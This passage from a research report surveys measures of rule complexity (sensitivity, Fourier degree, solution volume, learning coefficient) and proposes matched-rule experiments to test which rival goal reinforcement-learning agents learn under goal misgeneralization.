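Scimeca and colleagues call these sizes estimates of Kolmogorov complexity, but they are minimal network sizes. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook that Oh co-wrote, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) say that the number of parameters serves as an approximation. No one wrote a program for any of the cues, so the result concerns Carlsmith's parameter simplicity and is not direct evidence about re-writing simplicity. The figure for the orientation cue is only a lower limit, because none of the networks they tried learned that cue fully. The other sizes increase by a factor of nearly four at each step, as they would if the number of channels doubled, so the true minimum for scale or shape could be well below the reported figure.

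The last column of the table comes from a different experiment. Scimeca and colleagues took a network that relied on one cue, shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it on the ambiguous pictures and checked whether it still relied on that cue. The further they could shift the weights before the retrained network relied on a different cue, the larger the original cue's basin of attraction. Colour had the largest basin and orientation the smallest, as expected. But shape had a larger basin than scale, although networks preferred scale and needed only about a quarter as many parameters to learn it. The researchers say that the basins "largely" follow the order of preference. With only four cues, one reversal between the middle two doesn't settle whether minimal size and basin size are the same thing.

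The preference ranking exactly matches the ranking by minimal network size. This is suggestive, but a random ranking of four cues would match one time in 24. The cues also differ in availability. Any pixel of the object shows its colour, and counting the bright pixels gives a good estimate of its scale, while orientation depends on how the pixels are arranged. The experiment cannot separate minimal network size from availability or from description length. All four cues were equally predictive, an important control that an experiment on goals should copy.

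### Average sensitivity and Fourier degree

The average sensitivity of a rule is the number of input bits that change its output when flipped one at a time, averaged over all inputs. It depends only on which output the rule gives for each input, not on how the rule is written or stored. One can compute it by flipping each bit of every input in turn, counting the flips that change the output, and dividing by the number of inputs. This takes about 21 million checks for 20 input bits, and one can use a random sample of inputs when they are longer.

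In the four-cell maze, suppose two bits encode the agent's cell and two the cheese's. "Always move right" has an average sensitivity of 0, and "Move right if c > a, otherwise left" has an average sensitivity of 1.5 over the 16 possible inputs. But in four of those inputs the agent and the cheese share a cell, so the episode would already be over. Counting only flips between states in which the agent still has to act lowers the average to 0.67. Under the cell coding, flipping any one bit produces an impossible input, such as one with two agents or no cheese, so the measure has no sensible value. Average sensitivity therefore works best in environments where every combination of bits is a valid level.

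The measure has a close mathematical link to Fourier degree. Code each input bit as +1 or −1, and do the same for the output. One can then write any rule f as a weighted sum of products of input bits:

f(x) = Σ w(S) · χ(S, x)

Here S is a set of input bits and χ(S, x) is their product, which is +1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of them are −1. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025), which uses this decomposition, notes that these products, known as parity functions, are enough to build every function of the bits. The degree of a rule is the size of the largest set S whose weight w(S) is not zero. Average sensitivity is a weighted average of the sizes:

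AS(f) = Σ |S| · w(S)²

For example, the rule "both of two bits are on" is ½(−1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂). Each squared weight is ¼, so the average sensitivity is 0 + ¼ + ¼ + 2 · ¼ = 1, while the degree is 2. Average sensitivity never exceeds the degree, but it can be far lower. "All of ten bits are on" has degree 10 and an average sensitivity of only about 0.02, because its output is nearly always "no". Claiming that training favours low degree is therefore different from claiming that it favours low sensitivity. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* cites earlier evidence that many kinds of network favour low-degree solutions on such inputs, and suggests that degree can roughly approximate Kolmogorov complexity. The approximation is loose, since "the number of ones is odd" has the highest possible degree, yet a very short program can compute it.

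Image inputs need a continuous measure of complexity. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) proposes total variation. To compute it, one picks two training inputs, moves from one to the other in small steps, adds up the absolute changes in the network's output, and averages the sum over many pairs. A large total variation means the output swings up and down many times between inputs. The measure correlates closely with one based on Fourier analysis and is easier to compute.

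Researchers disagree about whether such measures capture enough. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for using sensitivity as a proxy for complexity, and proposes a definition that gives more weight to higher-order derivatives, which are hard for networks to learn. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* fits a polynomial to the trained network and measures the polynomial's effective degree. That degree tracked networks' performance on new data more closely than did sharpness, which measures how quickly the error rises when the weights change. All these measures are practical for a designer because they apply both to the rival goals before training and to the agent afterwards.

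### Solution volume

The solution volume of a rule is the share of a network's parameter settings that implement it. For a small network, we can estimate it by drawing the weights at random many times and counting how often the network follows the rule on every level. In the difference coding, we can calculate it exactly. With weight w and constant b, the agent moves right when w(c − a) + b is positive. It always moves right if b > 3|w|, and it heads for the cheese on every level if w > |b|. If w and b come from the same normal distribution, every direction in the plane of w and b is equally likely. Always moving right then covers an angle of about 37 degrees, or 10% of the circle, and heading for the cheese covers 90 degrees, or 25%.

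About 43% of all settings produce an agent that moves right on every training level. Of these agents, 59% head for the cheese on every distinguishing level, 24% always move right, and the remaining 17% turn left only when the cheese is far enough away. If training drew random settings until one passed every training level, trained agents would have each goal in these proportions.

An informal conjecture from 2022 applies this idea to goal misgeneralization. It assumes that a simple goal fixes fewer of a network's parameters. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a surface of suitable settings, and a goal that fixes two leaves a line. Training is more likely to reach the surface, so agents should tend to learn simple goals. The conjecture concerns policies more than goals, since weights encode actions. It therefore also assumes that simple goals usually allow simple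 policies, an assumption that fails in the maze with walls.

The volume hypothesis is a more general form of the idea. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a strong version, in which the probability that training ends at a given setting depends only on that setting's initial probability and training error. They think this is probably false for real networks, and endorse a weaker version that compares whole regions of good settings. The difference coding shows why the strong version can fail, since gradient training from zero always leads to the cheese goal there, whereas random draws would lead to it in only 59% of cases.

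Random draws are useless for larger networks, because almost none of them would do anything sensible. Scherlis and Belrose instead start from a trained network. They move its weights in a random direction until its behaviour has changed by more than a fixed amount, record the distance, repeat this in other directions and calculate a volume from the distances. The simple version usually underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because a few rare directions contain nearly all of it. Sampling those directions more often, and correcting for the oversampling, reduces the error. For a language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate the chance of drawing its behaviour at random at about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. They also found that overfitted networks occupied smaller volumes.

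This method measures only the region around one trained network, whereas a rule's full solution volume includes every region that implements it. Reordering 64 hidden units alone produces about 10^89 equivalent copies. The local figure is still useful for comparing two goals in the same architecture if the designer has trained agents that reliably pursue each one.

Solution volume also depends on the distribution the weights are drawn from. If the constant in the difference coding has three times the spread of the weight, the shares swap, and 25% of the settings produce "always move right". The designer should therefore compute the volume using the distribution that initializes the network in training.

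A deeper objection is that volume may not measure simplicity at all. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) argues that volume, as a basic explanation of why networks generalize, is "either tautological or ill-defined", because whether a solution generalizes depends on the test data as well as the training set. It treats large volumes as a consequence of a bias towards simple functions. Carlsmith gives a similar warning about "trivial simplicity". If we call a goal simple because it was likely to begin with, we learn nothing from finding that simple goals are likely.

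Researchers, including Scimeca and colleagues, often support the link between simplicity and volume with a result from algorithmic information theory. Under this result, the probability p(f) of drawing a function f at random is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity and a and b are constants. This is only an upper limit, so a simple function may still have a small volume. In the difference coding, the policy with the longer program has the larger volume. Carlsmith suspects that the theoretical result is close to empty, but gives more weight to experiments in which random networks mostly computed functions that were simple by an independent measure. An experiment on goals should likewise record each goal's volume but use a separate measure to define which goal is simpler.

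### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient describes how quickly the volume of good settings shrinks as one demands better performance. Take a trained network and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose error is at most ε above its own. For small ε,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor that sometimes appears. The exponent λ is the coefficient. In the three-parameter example, suppose the error grows with the square of the distance from the good settings. Around a surface λ is ½, and around a line it is 1. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter then divides the volume around the surface by 10 and the volume around the line by 100. In general, λ is half the number of parameters if every one of them matters in this way, and lower if some are redundant. It therefore works like a count of the parameters the solution really uses, which brings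 it close to Carlsmith's parameter simplicity.

Unlike solution volume, the coefficient does not depend on the scale of the weights. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that the coefficient stays the same under any smooth local change of coordinates. But it leaves out the overall size of the region, which is partly why Scherlis and Belrose prefer to measure volume directly. They also want to compare networks at realistic tolerances.

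The coefficient λ is also connected to description length. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network can be used to encode n data points so that the extra length, compared with a code based on the true distribution, grows as λ log n. The paper's code gives shorter descriptions to solutions that fill more parameter space. In experiments on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, models with larger estimated coefficients tended to be harder to compress. For compression that stores the weights less precisely, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. The two measures agree here partly because the network itself serves as the description language, so the result does not show that the coefficient matches the length of a program in Python.

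Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*. They replaced the error with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected return falls short of the best possible. To estimate the coefficient, they start from the trained weights and take many small, noisy steps, with a penalty that keeps the weights nearby. The estimate is the average rise in regret over these steps, multiplied by a known factor. If regret rises steeply in most directions, the coefficient is large.

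They trained agents in an 11 by 11 room without inner walls, where a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agents typically went through three stages, with sudden transitions between them. The mean estimates for 25 agents, each trained from a different seed, were as follows.

| Policy | Mean estimated coefficient | Standard deviation |
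|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability, whatever the input | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| Take a shortest path to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 |

The reward was the same throughout, so "reach the cheese" was equally short to state at every stage, but the policy that achieves it had a coefficient more than eleven times that of the first policy. During the last stage, the estimated coefficient drifted downwards while the behaviour hardly changed. The coefficient is therefore a property of the network's current weights, and two agents with the same policy can have different coefficients. A designer who wants to assign a number to a goal would have to measure many agents at a fixed point in training and average the results.

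The theory describes an idealized learner that gives each region of settings a probability based on its regret and its coefficient. After n episodes, the learner favours regions with a low value of

nG + λ log n

where G is the regret. If the more complex policy has lower regret, the simpler one can win at first, but loses once n is large enough. With the difference of about 203 between the last two coefficients and a hypothetical difference in regret of 0.01, the switch would come after about 250,000 episodes. Rival goals have the same regret on the training levels, so the first term cancels and the simpler solution stays ahead however long training lasts. *Patterning* (2026) likewise describes the coefficient as what decides between solutions that perform equally well.

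This is the most precise argument so far that simplicity should influence which goal an agent learns, but applying it has two problems. First, Elliott and colleagues say that how the idealized learner relates to actual training is still an open question. Second, their agents trained on many levels that distinguished the goals, so the policies differed in return as well as complexity. Agents also skipped the corner-seeking stage when later rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones and the cheese was in a random place more often.

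The other problem, specific to rival goals, is that the settings near a cheese-seeking agent may include corner-seeking agents, and they all count as equally good if regret is measured only on the training levels. In the four-cell maze with difference coding, small changes to the weights of either agent leave its training regret at zero, so λ is 0 for both. To give each goal its own coefficient, the designer has to measure how far the behaviour departs from that goal's policy on all levels, including the distinguishing ones. Scherlis and Belrose similarly measure changes in behaviour without reference to the correct answers.

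### Number of computation steps

The number of computation steps is the number of basic operations a rule needs to give an answer. Even a short program can need many steps. In the four-cell maze, "always move right" needs no comparisons and "move towards the cheese" needs one. In a maze with walls, both "reach the corner" and "reach the cheese" require a search for a route, so the two goals can take nearly the same number of steps even if one is harder to perceive. Carlsmith treats the number of steps as a matter of speed, separate from both of his senses of simplicity.

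A designer can compute the measure by writing an algorithm for each policy and counting its operations on every level. The count depends on what counts as one operation and on whether several can happen at once. Checking whether eight bits contain an odd number of ones takes seven operations in sequence, but only three rounds if each round combines the bits in pairs. Counting rounds suits a neural network better, because all the units in a layer work in parallel. A network without memory or loops passes every input through the same number of layers, so an easy level takes as long as a hard one. Goals can still differ in the smallest number of layers that a network of a given width needs, and a designer can look for that number by training shallower and shallower networks on each policy.

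## Constructing pairs of rules that differ on one measure

With these measures, a designer can choose the rival goals before training a single agent. The procedure has five steps.

1. Fix the language for writing rules down and the coding of the network's input, and keep both the same throughout.
2. List candidate rules with the same inputs and outputs, so that any of them can take another's place in a level.
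3. Score every candidate on every measure, over all the inputs that the environment can generate.
4. Keep pairs that differ widely on one measure and match on the rest.
5. Report every score, including those on which the pair still differs.

The scores should include how often each rule gives each answer. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) shows that a network with random weights is more likely to compute a rule that gives the same answer to most inputs than one that splits its answers evenly. In very wide networks, this bias grows with the number of layers. If one rule gives the answer "left" half of the time and its rival gives it nine times out of ten, that difference alone could determine which rule an agent learns.

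Ready-made families of rules rarely contain pairs that differ on only one measure. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built training sets from parity rules. Each cue is a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether an odd number of bits in a hidden half of the string are on. Paren can set a cue's predictivity exactly and makes the cue harder to learn by lengthening the string. But going from 8 to 16 bits raises the number of relevant bits, the Fourier degree and the average sensitivity from 4 to 8, and raises the description length from about 6 to 14 bits. Any of these measures could therefore explain a preference for the shorter string.

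The two designs that follow are hypothetical. Their figures come from direct calculation, and nobody appears to have trained agents on them.

### Two signs and sixteen rooms

A building has 16 rooms, numbered 0 to 15, and one of them contains cheese. Two signs hang at the entrance, each showing one of 16 symbols. A code translates each sign's symbols into room numbers. In training, both signs always indicate the room with the cheese, so "go to the room on the left sign" and "go to the room on the right sign" are rival goals. On distinguishing levels, the signs indicate different rooms.

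The left sign's code is a shift. Its symbols are numbered from 0 to 15, and each symbol's room number is the symbol's number plus 5, starting again from 0 after 15. There are 16 possible shifts, so specifying one takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The right sign's code assigns the rooms to its symbols in an arbitrary order. There are 16! such orders, about 21 trillion, so specifying one takes about 44 bits. Both codes use every room once.

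Suppose the network has one input for each symbol on each sign, 32 in all, and a fully connected first layer, in which every input feeds every unit. One can then predict the result without running the experiment. Each room has one input for the left sign and one for the right, and in training these two are always on together. If a seed produces an agent that follows the left sign, swapping the initial weights of the two inputs for every room produces an agent that follows the right sign. This is because the swapped network computes exactly what the original does on the training levels. Given the same random numbers, it takes the same actions, earns the same rewards and receives the same updates, with those for the paired inputs swapped. The two networks therefore still differ only by the swap when training ends.

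If the initial first-layer weights are drawn independently from the same distribution, the swapped weights are exactly as probable as the original ones. Over many seeds, agents that follow the left sign must therefore be as common as agents that follow the right one, even though one code takes eleven times as many bits as the other.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022) describe the general property behind this argument in *On the non-universality of deep learning*. With such a first layer, reordering the inputs affects gradient training only by changing the order in which the trained network expects them. Their result concerns supervised training of a network with a single numerical output. It also applies to reinforcement learning here because the swap doesn't change any training observation, so both agents go through the same episodes.

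The two inputs for a room are always on together during training, so their weights receive identical updates and the difference between the weights stays at its initial value, which depends on the seed. Many agents may therefore respond to both signs and behave erratically when the signs disagree, so the even split does not mean that half of the agents will firmly follow each sign.

The shift can be described briefly as "add 5" only under the designer's numbering of the symbols, and nothing in the network's input corresponds to that numbering. The designer could renumber the symbols so that the right sign had the shift and the left sign had the arbitrary code, without changing any training observation. So the pair cannot reveal a preference, even though it satisfies the recipe by differing only in description length. It would make a good control, because a clear departure from an even split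 would point to a fault in the environment or the code.

The argument does not cover a convolutional network that sees pictures of the symbols. Given suitable handling of the edges, training such a network treats shifted copies of an image alike, but it does not necessarily treat different symbols alike, because one may be easier to recognise than another.

### Bars instead of symbols

To give the network access to the order of the symbols, the designer can replace them with bars of length 0 to 15 and feed in each bar's length as a number. Neighbouring lengths then produce similar inputs, so a network could use the shift's regularity. But the shift is also smoother than an arbitrary code. As the bar grows by one unit at a time, the room number under "add 5" rises by 1 at 14 of the 15 steps and drops by 15 at the other, so the sizes of the changes sum to 29. For an arbitrary code, the sum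 averages 85. If an agent followed the sign with the shift, it might be because it favours short rules or because it favours smooth ones.

Multiplying by 7 instead of adding 5 removes most of this difference. The room is then the remainder after dividing seven times the bar's length by 16. If the language allows multiplying by an odd number and then shifting, it contains 128 such codes, and specifying each one takes 7 bits.

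| Code | Rooms for bars of length 0 to 15 | Bits | Sum of jumps, neighbouring bars | Sum of jumps, bars two apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 5 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 7 | 29 | 52 |
| Multiply by 7 | 0, 7, 14, 5, 12, 3, 10, 1, 8, 15, 6, 13, 4, 11, 2, 9 | 7 | 117 | 52 |
| Irregular | 9, 4, 13, 1, 8, 11, 6, 15, 2, 12, 7, 3, 14, 5, 10, 0 | 44 | 117 | 67 |

"Multiply by 7" and the irregular code have the same sum of jumps between neighbouring bars, but their description lengths differ widely. At least 254 million codes share that sum, so even in a language where the sum was already given, specifying one of them would take about 28 bits.

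The last column shows what remains. Under "multiply by 7", bars whose lengths differ by two units indicate rooms two apart, except where the numbering wraps round, so the code is two interleaved smooth sequences. It also maps even lengths to even-numbered rooms. A network might exploit either pattern, and the irregular code has neither.

A designer could look for an irregular code that matches these features too, but no irregular code can match every jump. Every jump under "multiply by 7" is either 7 or 9, and the only 32 codes with that property all multiply by 7 or 9 and then add a constant. Matching every jump would therefore produce two short codes, with no difference in description length to test.

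### Eight lights

Rules with yes-or-no inputs allow a closer match, because their average sensitivity and Fourier degree have exact values. Suppose there are two panels of eight lights, each with a rule that turns its pattern of lights into "left" or "right". In training, both rules give the side where the cheese is. All 256 patterns can occur on each panel. The table lists some candidate rules. Its bit counts cover only the rule itself, and a language that contains all these kinds of rule would need two or three more bits to specify the kind.

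| Rule | Bits | Patterns that mean "right" | Average sensitivity | Fourier degree | Lights that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all eight lights | 8 | 128 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parity of four of the lights | 8 | 128 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Arbitrary balanced table | 252 | 128 | about 4 | usually 8 | 8 |
| Balanced table selected for sensitivity | 247 | 128 | 4 | usually 8 | 8 |
| Pairs rule | 7 | 120 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
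| Table selected to match the pairs rule | 247 | 120 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

An arbitrary table lists the answer for each pattern. About 2²⁵² tables assign "right" to exactly half of the 256 patterns. In such a table, flipping one light changes the answer about half the time, so the average sensitivity is close to 4.

A parity rule over eight lights has a far shorter description than an arbitrary table, but it is twice as sensitive because flipping any light changes its answer. Agents should follow the parity rule if they favour short descriptions and the table if they favour low sensitivity.

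Even this contrast depends on the language the rules are written in. One such language requires every rule to be an OR of ANDs, such as "lights 1 and 2 are on, or light 4 is on and light 6 is off". Eight-light parity then needs 128 ANDs that each mention all eight lights, the most that any rule on eight lights can need. In a table, patterns that differ in one light often have the same answer and can share an AND, so the table is now the shorter rule. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) connects the length of a rule's shortest formula of this kind with the size of the weights that a network needs to implement it.

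The lights must also be free of noise. If each light has a small chance p of showing the wrong state, the parity of n lights is correct with probability ½(1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ), as Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) show in *Trapped by simplicity*. At p = 1%, that is 92.5% for eight lights, compared with about 96% for the table, so the panels would differ in predictivity as well. Such noise can easily go unnoticed, as it did when the shrunken images in Maze II lost the red line.

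**Four-light parity versus a table of equal sensitivity.** About one balanced table in 20 has an average sensitivity of exactly 4, so the designer can find one by drawing tables at random. Parity of four lights also has a sensitivity of 4, because flipping any of those four changes the answer and flipping any other light does not. The two rules differ in description length (8 bits for parity, 247 for the table) but match in average sensitivity and balance of answers.

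But the parity rule has a Fourier degree of 4 and depends on four lights, whereas the table usually has a degree of 8 and almost always depends on all eight. Choosing a table of degree 4 doesn't solve this, because few such tables also have an average sensitivity of 4, and those few are no longer arbitrary. Average sensitivity is a weighted average of the set sizes in the Fourier formula, so if no set is larger than four and the average is exactly four, every set must contain exactly four lights.

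**The pairs rule against a matching table.** A short rule that isn't a parity can remove both differences. The pairs rule divides the eight lights into four pairs and answers "right" if the number of pairs with both lights on is odd. Flipping a light changes the answer only if its partner is on, which is true half the time, so the average sensitivity is 8 × ½ = 4. The answer depends on all eight lights. The rule's Fourier formula contains all 256 products of lights, each with a weight of 1/16 or −1/16, so its degree is 8.

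An arbitrary table has nearly the same profile as the pairs rule. Peters and colleagues calculate that the squared Fourier weights of a random rule on n bits average 1/2ⁿ. Here that is 1/256, which is also the value of every squared weight in the pairs rule. The designer only has to pick a table with 120 "right" answers, an average sensitivity of exactly 4 and a degree of 8. This is the best match among these pairs of rules, with 7 bits for the pairs rule and 247 for the table.

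### How networks have dealt with parities and tables

Nobody has tested these pairs on an agent, but supervised experiments give some idea of what to expect. In Paren's experiments, both a simple fully connected network and a transformer learned the parity of 8 bits out of 16 from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs, and then answered the remaining inputs correctly. They could have memorised the 8,000 answers and responded at random to everything else. A bias toward low average sensitivity cannot explain why they didn't, because a rule that matched the memorised answers and was random elsewhere would have an average sensitivity of about 8, the same as the parity rule.

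However, the preference for parity depends on the amount of data. With 18 bits and 2,400 examples, Paren's transformer got 99.3% of the training answers right but only 53.7% of the test answers, so it had memorised the table. An agent trained on few panels might also learn the table more readily than the parity rule.

Paren also trained networks on two parity cues at once. One cue had 8 bits and a predictivity of 85%, and Paren varied the other from 6 to 12 bits and from 50% to 100% predictivity. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures learned to use the best cue available. Because one cue was usually more predictive, these results show how well a network finds the better cue but give little evidence about which of two equally predictive cues it would prefer. The same set-up could easily test that.

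Peters and colleagues come closest to a matched pair. They computed the correct answers from clean bits, then added noise to the bits and trained networks on the noisy versions. For most rules, the best way to predict the answer from noisy bits is a smoothed version of the rule, which gives each noisy input the most probable answer given the clean inputs it could have come from. In 3,200 experiments with random rules on five to eight relevant bits, transformers recovered the original rule less well when the smoothed version was much less sensitive. But the smoothed version also predicted the noisy data better in those cases, so the transformers might have learned it because it was more accurate.

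The researchers therefore searched for a rule whose smoothed version had almost the same error but a much lower average sensitivity. Transformers moved towards the smoothed version and failed to learn the original. When the training objective also rewarded high sensitivity, they learned the original, but only for a narrow range of reward strengths. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one item at a time, learned neither version and memorised the training data instead.

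This intervention is the strongest evidence so far that something close to average sensitivity influences which of two rules a network learns. The match was imperfect because the smoothed version is by definition at least as accurate on noisy data as the original. Peters and colleagues also did not match the rules on description length or network size. Their result suggests that a transformer would follow the arbitrary table rather than eight-light parity, but Paren's results give parity a better chance, so it would be informative to test the table against parity directly.

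Fourier degree may also affect which rule an agent learns. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) reports that some networks learn the lower-degree terms of a rule's Fourier formula first, but that this tendency does not always hold. The number of relevant bits matters too. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks learn the parity of k bits out of n in a number of steps that grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k. An agent that followed four-light parity rather than its table could be responding to the difference in degree or in the number of relevant bits, so the pairs rule is the safer test of description length.

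The result of a contest involving eight-light parity may depend on how the designer draws the initial weights. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that, as inputs get longer, certain fully connected networks can efficiently do even slightly better than chance on a rule only if its Fourier formula has a noticeable term with very few inputs or nearly all of them. The parity of all the inputs meets this condition, and they show that a network can learn it if its initial weights are all 0, 1 or −1. But in earlier experiments, networks with normally distributed initial weights had failed to learn it, and nobody had proved why. The theorem puts no strict limit on eight lights, because it applies as inputs get longer.

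### Measures that remain tied together

Paren lists seven or more competing definitions of a simple feature and expects them to be "highly correlated" except on carefully constructed functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights and recorded each network's output on a grid of inputs. They found a correlation between three measures of the output's complexity: its typical Fourier frequency, its polynomial order and how far a standard algorithm could compress it. Naturally occurring goals are therefore unlikely to differ on only one measure, so the designer has to construct artificial goals.

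Some measures are linked mathematically, which limits even artificial pairs. Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998 that rules with low average sensitivity depend on few inputs, at least approximately (cited in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, 2026). This hardly matters with eight lights and a sensitivity of 4, but on long inputs no rule can have very low sensitivity and really use hundreds of bits. At the other extreme, the only rules on eight lights with a sensitivity of 8 are eight-light parity and its reverse, so no arbitrary table can match their sensitivity.

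Theory sets an upper limit on a rule's solution volume, which falls as the rule's description gets longer, but no lower limit. A designer can therefore look for a short rule with a small volume, but is unlikely to find a very long rule with a large one.

For the pairs rule, the most important link is between description length and minimal network size. If each weight can take 256 values, a network with P weights can implement at most 256ᴾ rules. A network that can implement any of the about 2²⁴⁷ tables that match the pairs rule therefore needs at least 31 weights. The 2019 work on low entropy gives an upper limit by proving that one hidden layer of 137 units can express every rule on eight bits. Such a network has 1,371 parameters, while the pairs rule needs no more than 36. With eight lights, the smallest networks for the two rules could be similar in size or very different, and the designer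 has to train networks of increasing size to find out.

With twelve lights the uncertainty disappears, because a similar pairs rule needs at most 66 parameters, while most tables need at least 500 or so. If the gap in description length between a formula and an arbitrary table is large enough, there is always a gap in network size too.

One way round this is to use the binary digits of π, which look as random as coin flips but can be computed by a short program. The designer could search for a stretch of 256 digits with the right number of ones and the right sensitivity, use it as one panel's table, and produce the other panel's table by flipping a coin. The two tables should match on every measure that depends on the network, but only one has a short description. However, a small network with a fixed number of layers has no practical way to run the program, so it would have to store both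 tables in its weights. The likely result is an even split, as with the signs. Paren suggests further experiments on cryptographic and other algorithmically generated functions, which would test this prediction.

It therefore seems possible to make two rules differ only in description length, but mainly where the network cannot use the shorter description. Where it can, some other measure is likely to differ too. A designer can still narrow down the explanation by using several pairs of rules that leave different measures unmatched. If agents followed the pairs rule rather than its table, low sensitivity, low degree and a small number of relevant lights could not be the reason, and network size would be the main remaining explanation.

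Changing the network provides another check. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues treat the architecture as determining how probable each rule is before training, and deliberately vary this bias. Teney and colleagues found that networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged, strongly favour low frequencies whatever the size of their weights, while networks with sine units lose this bias as their weights grow. If low sensitivity drives the choice between eight-light parity and the table, switching to sine units with large weights should move agents towards parity. The switch should have little effect on the choice between the pairs rule and its table, because the two have almost the same Fourier profile.

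## Rebuilding the coin task and the maze task

An agent can show which of two rules it follows only if the rules are part of a task. This section proposes two level designs that build pairs of light rules into new versions of the coin task and the maze task. The figures for both designs are calculations, not experimental results.

Both designs use Boolean grids of ones and zeros, like those of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, instead of Procgen's images. Cobbe and colleagues made the Procgen games easy to compare by giving them all the same image format and the same 15 actions, but such images caused the problems with visibility and colour channels in Maze II. No object can be too thin to see in a Boolean grid. Training is also faster. A run of 200 million steps in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' simpler mazes took about 40 minutes on one GPU, compared with about 24 hours for a Procgen game.

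The network still needs to be reasonably large. Cobbe and colleagues found that an older, smaller convolutional network almost completely failed to train on their varied levels. Shrinking the network to make its complexity easier to calculate may cause the same problem.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. The condition applies in only one direction because they were studying whether training discourages the proxy. A fair comparison between two goals needs it to hold in both directions, since otherwise the reward could favour one of them. The training levels below meet this requirement because the two rival goals always lead to the same object.

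### The coin task with two tags

In the proposed version of CoinRun, the agent starts in the middle and the target can be on either side, so always moving right fails half the time. Each object carries two tags of eight lights, and each tag has its own rule. These rules replace the coin and the level's end as the rival goals. The main comparison is between the pairs rule and a table that matches it.

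A program can generate a training level in five steps.

1. Make a strip of 21 cells with a wall at each end, and put the agent in the middle cell.
2. Put one object on each side, 5 to 9 cells from the agent, drawing the two distances separately.
3. Put up to two blocks between the agent and each object, never side by side.
4. Choose at random which object is the target. The other is the decoy.
5. On the target, draw one tag from the patterns that satisfy the pairs rule and the other from those that satisfy the table. On the decoy, draw two patterns that fail their rules.

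The agent can step left, step right, jump left or jump right. Blocks stop steps. A jump carries the agent over one block to the cell behind it, and does nothing if there is no block to jump over. Touching either object ends the episode, with a reward of 1 for the target and 0 for the decoy. The agent's input is 19 Boolean strips, with one each for the blocks, the agent and the objects, and one for each of the 16 lights. The agent sees the whole level from the start, whereas in CoinRun the coin came into view only near the end.

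Both tags occupy the same cell and the same number of strips. If the initial weights all come from one distribution, untrained networks should, on average, treat the two groups of eight strips the same. The designer can check this with a control in which both tags use the same rule. Agents should then split evenly between the tags.

All 256 patterns of each tag have to appear in training, because no agent could infer the table's output for a missing pattern. The target can carry 14,400 combinations of tags and the decoy 18,496, which gives about 266 million combinations per level, too many for an agent to succeed by memorizing levels.

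The table from the previous section must also match the pairs rule in the average number of lights on. Patterns that satisfy the pairs rule have 4.27 lights on average, and patterns that fail it have 3.76. If the table had no similar difference, an agent that simply went to the object with more lights on would often choose the pairs rule's object in the test, and so would seem to prefer the short rule.

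The remedy is a table that accepts as many patterns as the pairs rule does at every number of lights:

| Lights on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that satisfy the rule | 0 | 0 | 4 | 24 | 48 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

About 2¹⁹² tables have these counts, which also fix the Fourier degree at 8. The average sensitivity of such tables is centred on 4, so a short random search will find one where it is exactly 4. Specifying that table still takes almost 190 bits, compared with 7 for the pairs rule.

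In the main test levels, one object satisfies only the pairs rule and the other satisfies only the table. Both are the same distance away, behind the same number of blocks. The designer should run each level twice, swapping the objects' positions, so that a habit of turning right does not look like a preference for a rule. Two other kinds of level show whether the agent uses both rules.

| Objects on the level | Agent follows the pairs rule | Agent follows the table | Agent accepts either | Agent requires both |
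|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs rule only; table only | Pairs object | Table object | No fixed choice | No fixed choice |
| Pairs rule only; neither | Pairs object | No fixed choice | Pairs object | No fixed choice |
| Table only; neither | No fixed choice | Table object | Table object | No fixed choice |

The main test alone could not tell an agent that accepts either rule from one that requires both.

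The same levels work with the other pairs of rules from the previous section. Each entry is a prediction of which rule most agents will follow if the measure on the left determines what they learn.

| Measure | Pairs rule or matching table | Eight-light parity or balanced table | Four-light parity or table of equal sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | Pairs rule | Parity | Parity |
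| Average sensitivity | Even split | Table | Even split |
| Fourier degree | Even split | Usually even split | Usually parity |
| Rounds of computation | Pairs rule | Parity | Parity |
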